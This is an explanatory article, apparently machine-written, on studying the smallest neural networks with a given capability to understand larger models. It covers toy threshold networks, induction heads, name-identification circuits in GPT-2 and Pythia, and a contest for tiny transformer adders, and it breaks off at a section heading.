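# Searching for the smallest network with a given capability as a way to understand larger models

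## What the strategy is and what it assumes

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. One strategy is to look for the smallest network that has a given capability, meaning that it performs a task to a stated accuracy on a stated set of inputs. Researchers shrink a network as far as they can without losing the capability, or build one up until the capability first appears. They then study the resulting network's mechanism, the steps by which it turns inputs into outputs, in the hope that much larger models go through the same steps.

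Nobody designs those steps. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025) compares developers to a gardener who tends a tomato plant without knowing how it works.

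### A network of three neurons

A lamp with four switches, A to D, should light when A and B are both on and also, as an exception, when all four are off. The task comes from Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky's *Skeletonization* (1989), and three neurons are enough to do it.

A *neuron* multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the total. In the simplest version, it outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 if not. A switch counts as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. One neuron has weights of 1 for A and B, weights of 0 for C and D, and a threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 1 only when A and B are both on. Another has a weight of −1 for all four switches and a threshold of −0.5, so it outputs 1 only when every switch is off. The last neuron takes in the outputs of these two, each with a weight of 1, and lights the lamp if the total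 exceeds 0.5.

The two neurons next to the switches form a *layer*, a group that works side by side on the same inputs. It is a hidden layer, because it lies between input and output, and its *width* is two, the number of neurons in it. The weights and thresholds together are the network's *parameters*. There are thirteen: eight weights and two thresholds in the hidden layer, then two weights and a threshold at the lamp. Training would find such numbers automatically. A program starts from random values, measures the error on examples and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the error, over and over. (The nudging needs a smoother rule than an on-off threshold, so real networks use curves.)

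Most language models are *transformers*, which process text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token as having a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting values and the outputs of all earlier layers. An *attention head* moves information from one token's stream to another's. Neurons are in separate layers and work on one token at a time.

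The lamp network becomes a transformer if the switches arrive as four tokens in a row. The neurons at the last token, D, then no longer receive the other three switches directly. One attention head can average the first two tokens and put the result in one slot of D's stream, while another averages all four and fills a second slot. The rule neuron then checks whether the first average is 1, the exception neuron checks whether the second is 0, and the result goes back into the stream. The stream is a list of numbers, and a transformer's width usually means the length of that list. According to Elhage and colleagues, it runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

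### Ways to a small network, and ways to measure it

Setting the weights by hand, as above, is one way to get a small network. Sun and Toneva (2026) did this with transformers in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coding six to check whether a row of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. A researcher can also train smaller and smaller networks from scratch. Elhage and colleagues studied only transformers with at most two layers, all of them attention layers, compared with 96 layers in GPT-3.

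*Pruning* instead starts with a large trained network and removes weights, neurons or connections while trying to keep the performance. Researchers can also restrict the network during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Such a model is called *weight-sparse*, while an ordinary, *dense* model has almost no weights equal to zero.

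These routes measure a network's size in different ways, and a claim to have found the smallest network means little unless the measure is stated. The lamp network has thirteen parameters, but two of its weights are zero, so its size is eleven if only nonzero parameters count. Gao and colleagues can widen a model while keeping its number of nonzero parameters constant, so whether the model has grown depends on the measure. They also count the nodes and connections involved in a single task. By this count, a single neuron that takes in one number from the residual stream and adds one number back amounts to three nodes and two connections. Depth, the number of layers, is another measure.

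It also matters whether "smallest" refers to what a network can do or to what training can find. The *representational minimum* is the smallest size at which some setting of the weights performs the task, even if a person has to choose those weights. For the lamp, this minimum is provably two hidden neurons, given threshold neurons in this arrangement. Suppose a single neuron could do the job, with weights a and b on the first two switches and threshold t. The lamp must light when everything is off, so 0 > t, and when only A and B are on, so a + b > t. Adding these gives a + b > 2t. But the lamp must stay dark for A alone and for B alone, so neither a nor b exceeds t, and a + b is at most 2t, which is a contradiction. Placing another neuron after the first would not help, since it could only pass on or reverse the first neuron's output.

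The *trainable minimum* is the smallest size at which a general training method finds working weights. It cannot be lower than the representational minimum and is often higher.

### Trimming a network in order to understand it

Mozer and Smolensky wanted smaller networks for several reasons, including faster learning, better performance on new inputs, and understanding how the networks worked. They wrote that looking inside a network, like looking inside a brain, reveals only "a big pile of goo". They hoped to replace an enormous number of parameters with a few rules, and thought a simple network that is right in 95% of cases might be preferable to a complex one that is always right.

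Mozer and Smolensky's procedure trains a network, removes the least relevant neuron, retrains, and repeats. They defined a neuron's *relevance* as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Large outgoing weights are a poor guide to relevance because their effects may cancel. Computing relevance directly takes a full pass through the training examples for every neuron, so they estimated it instead. They multiplied each neuron's output by a coefficient that is 1 when the neuron is fully active and 0 when it is removed. The rate at which the error rises as the coefficient starts to fall from 1 gives an estimate of the neuron's relevance, and one backward pass through the network computes this rate for all neurons at once.

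On the lamp task, training with two hidden neurons produced one neuron for the rule and one for the exception, as described above. Over 100 runs, the rule neuron had a mean relevance of 1.49 and the exception neuron 0.17. Trimming would therefore remove the exception neuron first and leave a skeleton with a one-sentence rule (the lamp lights if A and B are on) that is right in 15 of the 16 possible cases. The ranking depended on the error measure, though. With the squared error usually used in training, the exception neuron had a slightly higher relevance than the rule neuron.

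Another of their tasks shows the gap between the two minimums. The network has six inputs, and two of them determine which of the other four it should copy to the output. When Mozer and Smolensky trained networks with four hidden neurons from the start, 17 of 100 runs failed to find a solution within the time allowed. When they started with eight and trimmed down to four, every run succeeded, and the whole process took less training. Four hidden neurons were therefore enough for the task, but training found a solution reliably only when it started with more.

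Their third example shows a difficulty that recurs throughout this line of research. The network had to sort pictures of trains into eastbound and westbound using seven features, though certain pairs of features are enough. When trained on all seven, it used nearly all of them, since six correlate with the answer. When trimmed to two inputs, it kept a sufficient pair in each of 100 runs. Random trimming would succeed only 9.5% of the time, because only two of the 21 possible pairs are sufficient. Trimming is therefore an impressive way to find a short rule for the trains, but it gives a less impressive account of the seven-input network, which had not been following that rule.

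A *circuit* is a part of a network said to carry out one task. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) formally defines it as a subgraph, which consists of some of the network's nodes and some of the edges between them. A circuit is *faithful* if it gives the same answers as the original network and works in the same way. Researchers usually check this by *ablation*, which switches off part of a network by replacing its activation with zero, its average or some other chosen value. Gao and colleagues ablate everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, then ablate only the circuit to test whether it is necessary. They add that this is not a perfect measure of faithfulness.

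Ablating one part at a time can mislead even in a very small network. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, a neuroscientist's essay in defence of toy models, describes a network with a single hidden neuron in which silencing neurons or connections one by one did not give an accurate picture of how it worked. Redundancy is one way ablation can mislead. If the lamp network had a second copy of its rule neuron, removing either copy would change nothing, so each would have a relevance of zero, although together they carry the rule.

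### Three premises

The step from a minimal network to a large model rests on three claims.

1. A small network has so few parts that little of its mechanism can escape notice.
2. People can therefore understand how it works.
3. Large models with the same capability use the same mechanism.

Repeated cases in which shrinking a network leaves parts with one job each, and a full inventory of those parts leaves nothing unexplained, would support the claim about few parts. Evidence that shrinking instead makes the same neurons do several jobs would weaken it. This happens in *superposition*, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The claim would also be weaker if many different circuits of the same small size explained the behaviour equally well.

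Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. They divide the work into taking the network apart, describing what each part does and testing the description. By this standard, the best evidence of understanding is a successful prediction of something surprising, such as an error on a kind of input that nobody had tried. The evidence against it would be that people can see every weight in the network but still cannot predict its behaviour without running it.

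The claim about large models matters most, because without it the researcher has understood only one small network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call its general form the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits recur across tasks and models, so knowledge may transfer from toy models to the largest ones. Gao and colleagues say only that it is plausible that transformers of all sizes, sparse and dense, share "universal circuit motifs". The claim would be supported if researchers found the small network's mechanism inside a large model and showed that ablating it there did the damage predicted from the small network. It would be weakened if a large model reached the same answers by other steps. The evidence would be mixed if a large model contained the mechanism but relied on it for only part of the behaviour.

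### What "the same" can mean

Whether a large model uses the same mechanism as a small one depends on what counts as the same. In the loosest sense, the two models produce the same outputs for the same inputs. In a stricter sense, they use the same abstract algorithm, and in the strictest, they have the same parts joined by the same connections. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished the first two senses. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a posting in a University of Southampton discussion archive, defines "weak equivalence" as a match in input and output alone, and "strong equivalence" as requiring the same program, on whatever hardware.

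The lamp example illustrates all of them. A network with five hidden neurons, one for each of the five switch settings that should light the lamp, gives the same outputs as the original network but uses a different algorithm. It matches the switches against a list of settings, while the original applies a rule and an exception. The network with a duplicate rule neuron runs the original algorithm on a different set of neurons.

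Sun and Toneva built a test for the middle grade that does not require knowing the algorithm beforehand. It alters components that play no role in the task to make variants of each model, then compares the models' internal activations. If a model resembles the other model's variants about as closely as it resembles its own, the test counts the two as running the same algorithm. They tried it on their six hand-coded transformers, of which four sort the ten numbers and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 versions of each, with different architectures and weights. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so outputs alone could hardly separate them. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, versions of the same algorithm scored high, different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, and sorting against counting averaged 0.01.

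A test like this could justify the inference that the strategy needs. Sun and Toneva argue that if a small model and a large one share an algorithm, an analysis of the small one also interprets the large one. Requiring the two models to have the same components would be too strict, since they note that in one family of language models, the larger members use more components for a task although the algorithm stays the same. The test must also compare more than outputs, because every network that performs the task perfectly would pass a test of outputs alone.

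### The case for starting small

Defenders of the strategy also point to how other sciences have developed. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a reliable way to understand a complex system is to study simplified but representative cases in which one can calculate. Physicists use the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom to build intuition about much larger classes of systems. One counterpart in machine learning is the deep linear network, whose neurons apply no nonlinear function. Under simplifying assumptions, its entire training process can be solved exactly, and the solution shows that the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks behave similarly, often learning simpler functions before more complex ones.

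The Transmitter's essay also argues that toy models are useful for testing methods of analysis. Nobody knows the right answer for a large model, so nobody can tell whether a method has found it. A toy model has a known answer to check against, and a method that fails on a toy model is unlikely to work on a large one. The essay uses Borges's story of a map as large as the kingdom it depicts to argue that a model as complicated as its subject explains nothing. Google Research's *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?* takes a similar approach and reverse engineers a tiny model because starting small makes the work easier.

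All of these defenders acknowledge that small systems don't settle everything. The Google researchers say it is not yet clear how to apply such techniques to the largest models. The Transmitter's essay says that some phenomena appear only at scale, such as the progression from edges to shapes to objects across the layers of a deep vision network. Simon and colleagues write that each of the current nonlinear toy models covers only part of how networks learn. They add that networks can become simpler as they grow, much as the ideal gas law comes from imagining infinitely many particles, and they expect their own theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. They also argue for studying simple, representative cases, which is not quite the same as arguing for the smallest. Hydrogen is the smallest atom, but physicists value it because they can solve it and because much of the solution carries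 over to other atoms.

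## Shallow transformers: continuing repeated text and choosing the right name

Each attention layer gives a transformer one more chance to move information between tokens, so removing layers shows how many such rounds a task needs. This approach has worked well for continuing text that has appeared before. Small two-layer networks learn to do this in steps that people can follow completely, and much larger models contain attention heads that behave the same way. The approach has been less successful for choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. Two heads in one layer can do a simplified version of that task, but GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, uses about 26 heads and mostly different steps.

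### How an induction head works

An attention head computes three lists of numbers from each token's residual stream: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far to get weights that add up to 1, which determine how much information comes from each token. The values contain that information. The head averages them using the weights and adds the result to the current token's stream.

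Suppose a model has to continue "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs", and the text consists of six tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mrs | Durs | ley | smiled | . | Mrs |
| Record added in layer 1 | none | after "Mrs" | after "Durs" | after "ley" | after "smiled" | after "." |

In the first layer, a *previous-token head* gives each token a record of the token before it. In the second layer, another head computes its keys from those records. At position 6, its query amounts to "after Mrs", which matches the key at position 2. The head puts nearly all its attention weight there and copies the token, which raises the score of "Durs" as the next token. If the model then outputs "Durs", the query at position 7 amounts to "after Durs", which matches the key at position 3, and "ley" comes next. The two heads can repeat a whole passage this way, whatever the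 words are. Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism in a two-layer attention-only model and named the second head an *induction head*.

A single layer cannot do this, because all its heads compute their keys before any of them adds to the residual stream. The key at position 2 can therefore depend on "Durs" and on the position, but not on "Mrs". A head at position 6 could still attend to the earlier "Mrs", but copying it would only predict "Mrs" again.

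One-layer models learn a cruder way to continue repeated text. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head in such a model amounts to a table of *skip-trigrams*, rules that make a third token more likely when one token appeared earlier and a second is the current one. In their one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied earlier tokens to places where they seemed plausible. The tables also explained some odd errors. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because it matches the first two tokens separately from predicting the third.

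This model had fewer layers but was no easier to understand. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table of predictions has about 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the model to knowing what it means to query a large database. The two-layer mechanism, by contrast, can be described in a paragraph. This counts against the assumption that the smaller of two networks is always easier to understand.

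The account of induction heads has also passed some tests. Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a row of random tokens, repeated three times, so that ordinary word statistics were useless. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens. The mechanism should also cause certain mistakes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after induction heads formed. The model got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

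### How many layers a lookup needs

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that one layer is poorly suited to this task, whatever its weights. Their proof uses a puzzle in which Alice has k bits and Bob has a number between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then give the bit at the position given by his number. Alice does not know the number, so her message needs at least k bits.

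Now suppose a one-layer transformer can continue repeated text. Alice and Bob can then use it to solve their puzzle. They write a row in which Alice's bits fill every second place. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the row ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the row is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. To continue it correctly, the transformer must output the token that followed the first question mark, which is 0, the bit Bob wants.

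In a single layer, however, the final token receives only a weighted average over the row, and Alice can compute her part of that average alone. For each head she sends Bob one averaged value and one total weight, and he adds his own part. Her message is therefore about h × m × p bits long, where h is the number of heads, m the width and p the number of bits per stored number. Since the message needs at least k bits, h × m × p must grow in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, and p needs to grow only as the logarithm of the length.

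The theorem does not rule out a one-layer solution at practical sizes. The one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads, a width of 768 and room for 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number, h × m × p is about 147,000, many times the length of the text. Yet training never produced induction heads in these models. For networks of this size, the evidence that the trainable minimum is two layers is therefore better than the evidence about the representational minimum.

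Later results show that the depth needed depends on exactly what the network has to look up. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, studied a simpler task in which the input is a row of bits and a number i, and the output is the i-th bit. One small transformer layer is enough if i comes last, since the last token's query can contain i and every key can contain its own position. If i comes first, the task takes two layers, because one layer must first bring i to the token that gives the answer. The opposite order is easier for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a running memory. They need one small layer if i comes first, but no fixed number of small layers is enough if i comes last, because the memory would have to hold the entire row. In training runs with 64 bits, the configurations that the theory rules out failed every time.

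Other researchers have studied a harder lookup, in which an induction head of order k matches the last k tokens instead of only the last one. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves that, under a technical assumption, two attention-only layers with one head each cannot do this for k of 4 or more. The proof covers only models without neurons. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) gives a two-layer solution for every k. The earlier general solution used three layers.

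Lookups can also form a chain. In a two-hop task, the network finds the previous occurrence of the last token, moves to the token after it, and repeats the lookup from there. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention-only layer with k heads cannot handle k + 1 hops. The proof uses texts of only 4k + 3 tokens, so a single head fails at two hops on a text of seven tokens. For a related task that chains k functions, Kozachinskiy and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Chen and colleagues that small transformers need k layers when tokens receive information only from earlier ones, as is usual.

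### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They could not work out the mechanism from the large models' weights, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score. This test makes the heads easy to find, but it doesn't show that they share a mechanism. The researchers saw evidence that GPT-2 has induction heads that behave the same way on repeated text but work differently. In these, an earlier head copies the *position* of the previous "Mrs" to the current one, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

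Their larger claim was that induction heads account for most *in-context learning*, meaning that models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. In every model with more than one layer, the difference jumped early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same short period, and one-layer models showed neither change.

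The small network's mechanism also suggested an experiment. If the first layer matters only because it gives each token information about the previous one, then a model that gets this information another way should need one fewer layer. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the token's own key and the previous token's key. One-layer models with this change showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence for the strategy, because analyzing a tiny network led to a correct prediction about which change would lower the minimum size.

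The evidence gets weaker as the models grow. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, and Olsson and colleagues called this evidence strong and causal. For small models with neurons, they rated the causal support for the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning as medium. For large models, they had only correlations from about 15 snapshots of each training run, and they did no ablations. They warned that other combinations of heads might form at the same time as induction heads and matter more in large models.

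They did find heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that met the definition and could also match text that wasn't an exact repeat. When a sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head attended to the word that should come next, despite differences in word order. Another sorted made-up phrases such as "purple snake" into categories and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. Because these are a few chosen cases, they show that induction heads can do more than copy, but not how much of the model's learning these heads explain.

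Other researchers have since ablated induction heads in larger models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed a small share of the induction heads from two models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to random guessing. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all the identified induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance when learning artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so either it had another way to do part of the task or the researchers missed some of its induction heads. Pattern tasks are well suited to induction heads, and none of these results settles whether models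 rely mainly on them for ordinary text.

### Choosing a name with two heads

In *indirect object identification*, a model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The right answer is the name that has appeared only once.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduced the name-choosing task to symbols. Each input has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and an end marker. After "John Mary John", the model should output "Mary". With six names, there are only 60 possible sequences (6 × 5 × 2). The networks had no neurons and a residual stream of eight numbers per token.

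A one-layer transformer with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it got every case right. The first head attends equally to the two opening names and raises both their scores. The second head mainly raises the right name's score and lowers the wrong one's. Suppose Mary is the right name. If the first head adds 1 to both names, and the second subtracts 1 from John and adds 1 to Mary, the totals are 0 for John and 2 for Mary. Adhikari notes that the two roles are not completely separate, since the second head also adds something to the sum of the two scores.

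Part of Adhikari's explanation is doubtful. It describes the second head as attending to the repeated name and to the opening name that isn't repeated, but a head in a single layer cannot make that choice for a given pair. The query at the end marker is the same for every input, and the keys of the opening names cannot depend on the name that comes after them, so the ratio of attention between any two opening names is the same whichever one is repeated. The published pattern is an average over all pairs and could arise if some names receive more attention than others. Every training batch also contained all 60 sequences, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the model learned a general rule or one fitted to these six names.

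A network with two layers of one head each performed about as well, but its second head depended on the output of the first. When Adhikari removed that output from the second head's queries, accuracy fell by about 100%. Removing it from the values lowered accuracy by about 93%, and removing it from the keys by only about 27%. Two very small networks trained on the same 60 sequences therefore learned different mechanisms, and a larger model could resemble one but not the other.

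### Twenty-six heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied the task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They built their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, so its measured performance depends on the prompts and the scoring rule.

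To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They replaced what one head sends along one route with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names, and measured how far the gap between the scores of the two names shrank. In the example about the store, the resulting account goes like this:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and record where it is. Previous-token heads and induction heads produce a similar record by another route.
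2. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) collect this record and change the queries of the next group of heads, so that these avoid the first "John".
3. *Name-mover heads* then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Here, unusually, the induction heads supply a pointer to an earlier position instead of predicting the next token. The record contains the repeated name and its position, and the position affects the final scores more than twice as much as the name does.

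The two-head model has almost none of these roles:

| Role | Heads in GPT-2 small | Heads in the two-head model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that a name has appeared before | 3 | none |
| Recording the previous token | 2 | none |
| Induction | 4 | none |
| Steering attention away from the repeated name | 4 | none |
| Copying the remaining name | 3 | none |
| Lowering the score of the right name | 2 | none |
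| Taking over if the name movers fail | 8 | none |
| Copying both names equally | 2 of the 8 backup heads | 1 |
| Raising the right name and lowering the wrong one | none reported | 1 |

Wang and colleagues did not expect to find the eight *backup* heads. When they switched off all three name movers at once, the gap between the names shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Ablating only the name movers would have suggested that they hardly mattered.

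With everything outside the circuit switched off, the 26 heads kept 87% of the gap. The circuit also helped the researchers predict an error. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause mistakes. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence that repeated John instead did no harm. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but a successful prediction is still the kind of evidence we should expect from an explanation.

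The explanation has gaps. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, and found differences of up to 87% of the original gap. Many of those sets mixed heads from several roles and had no obvious interpretation. They also did not study the neurons. Removing all the neuron layers after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the neurons matter in some way.

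### Why the circuits differ

The simplest explanation is that the two networks had different tasks. In the symbolic version, the repeated name is always in the same place, so a head can find it by position alone and lower its score. In English sentences its position varies, so a network first has to work out which name is repeated. GPT-2 small's method still works when the position changes. When Wang and colleagues tested a signal from sentences with longer openings, the gap between the names' scores hardly changed (3.57 against 3.56). The need to find the repeated name in different positions is a good explanation for why GPT-2 small has heads that detect repetition and heads that pass the result on.

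GPT-2 may use these particular heads because of its training data. It learned from general text, in which induction heads are useful for many other purposes. Once they exist, a circuit for names can easily use their output. Adhikari suggests that having to do many tasks at once makes circuits in large models more complex than any one task requires. This is plausible, but the two-head experiment cannot show it because the task, the data and the architecture all changed together.

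Redundancy explains the number of heads better than it explains the variety of their roles. Eight of the 26 are backups. Wang and colleagues also tried a reduced circuit of 13 heads that left out the backups, the heads that lower the right name's score, and a few less distinct heads. It matched the full model's performance about as well as the 26 did, although it was easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete. They guessed, but did not test, that backups arise from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

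The simpler task probably explains most of the missing roles, and redundancy probably explains many of the extra heads. A small network trained on varied English sentences would be a fairer comparison. If it developed heads that detect repetition and steer attention, the simpler task would be the likely reason they were missing before. If it still learned a shortcut, GPT-2's general training would look more important.

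### Circuits across model sizes

Comparisons between ordinary language models of different sizes avoid some of these problems. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the name circuit through the training of several Pythia models, which share their data and much of their design. Pythia-70M did not learn the task, but the models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters all used name movers and S-inhibition heads.

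Tigges and colleagues first worked out the steps in the 160-million-parameter model, then measured how much each step mattered in the larger ones. The scores were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. These results support the idea that the models share an algorithm, although scores below 100% mean that components the study didn't look for may also contribute. Individual heads changed roles during training, but the overall steps stayed the same. For example, one head in the smallest of these models became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion.

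The models also differed in which heads they used. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones did. Both Pythia and GPT-2 small have heads that lower the score of a name already in the text, but in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong name, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the score of the right one. Larger models tended to have more parts in their circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 for the name task. Even so, a circuit can make up a smaller share of a larger model. On another task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the circuit used about 30% of all connections in Pythia-70M but only about 3% in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.

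A shared family may explain much of this stability. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, and found that some of the heads acting directly on the output did not attend to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism than name movers. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. To destroy 80% of the performance on the name task, Venkatesh had to remove two to five heads from the Pythia models but only one from each Qwen model, up to 7 billion parameters. For repeated text, the same drop required removing 22 and 28 heads from the two larger Pythia models and two to six from the Qwen models.

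Venkatesh attributes this to a design in which groups of heads share keys and values. But the comparison is less clear than it looks from the numbers. In the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, six heads share each set of values, so removing one set disables six heads. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical part for both names and facts is in the first layer, so it may do general preparation that many tasks need. The two families also differ in their training data, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, although Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in that model's name circuit. The two studies used different tests, so whether a mechanism seems to persist or disappear may depend on the test.

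Some capabilities do not appear in smaller models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Chinchilla was right 68% of the time, while the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing among four letters. The researchers suspected that the smaller versions failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a network. A small network trained on such questions might therefore manage it, but nobody could have found the circuit by studying a smaller Chinchilla.

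The methods from small models worked on the 70-billion-parameter model, though they were better at locating its important parts than at explaining them. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 parts near the end of the circuit, 32 of them attention heads, that provided 80% of the total direct effect favouring the correct letter. Some of these heads attended to the correct letter and copied it, apparently by using a feature for "the n-th item in a list". When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of the behaviour.

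Transfer is most doubtful between models of different design. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models with roughly a billion parameters each and reports that their circuits for multi-step tasks differ by architecture. If the same is true at 70 billion parameters, a circuit found in one leading model would not carry over to another, and researchers would have to analyse each model separately. According to the paper, broader regularities may still hold, such as a shared reliance on previous-token heads within one class of models. In all three models, induction and previous-token circuits formed within the first 2% of training.

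## Adding ten-digit numbers with a few dozen parameters

Addition is a cleaner test than choosing names because it has an exact definition and most people know a complete method for it. In early 2026, the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos started AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. Entrants have reduced trained adders from thousands of parameters to about 60, and adders with hand-set weights to ten or fewer. Some of these networks are small enough for a reader to work through patiently by hand. But they do not all add in the same way, and their sizes depend heavily on what counts as a parameter.

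### The contest and its threshold

Papailiopoulos began by asking two coding agents to train the smallest adder they could. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex one with 1,644. The contest then opened to everyone. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums exactly right. It must contain self-attention and write its answer one token at a time, using each new token as input for the next. The surrounding program must be generic enough to run a different task with different weights, since otherwise ordinary code could do the carrying. Entrants may choose the input format, such as writing all numbers backwards, with the ones digit first.

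Only distinct parameters count, so a weight that appears in five places counts once. Position codes count only if they are learned rather than set by a fixed formula. The leaderboard lists networks with hand-set weights separately from those whose weights were found by a general training method, so it tracks both the smallest network that can represent addition and the smallest that can be trained to do it. In April 2026 the best hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the best trained entry had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained network with 57. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes one with five, whose weights an AI agent chose without training, in eight minutes and for about a dollar. Both networks got all 10,010 test sums right, including ten edge cases such as sums with very long carries.

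These numbers are records, and nobody has proved that they are minimums. Early on, several entrants independently found that accuracy collapsed below about 800 parameters, but that limit came from the methods people had tried. Others later trained a network with 311 parameters that was 99.999% accurate, partly by storing each large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones.

The 99% threshold matters too, because a network can pass it without a complete method of carrying. In February 2026, Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* described a design that uses only the current column and the two columns to its right. Liu estimated its accuracy at 99.5%, since it would fail only on three carries in a row. That is about right for individual digits of the answer but too high for whole answers. The design fails when a column that sums to at least 10 (probability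 0.45) has two columns to its left that each sum to exactly 9 (probability 0.1 each). This can start in any of eight columns, so the design would get about 8 × 0.0045, or 3.6%, of random sums wrong and would not qualify. An adder that used one more column would fail on only about 0.3% and would qualify, although it would get 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong. Most entries on the leaderboard scored 100%, but "can add ten-digit numbers" strictly means only that a network reached 99% on the test.

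### Finding the carry in the digits already written

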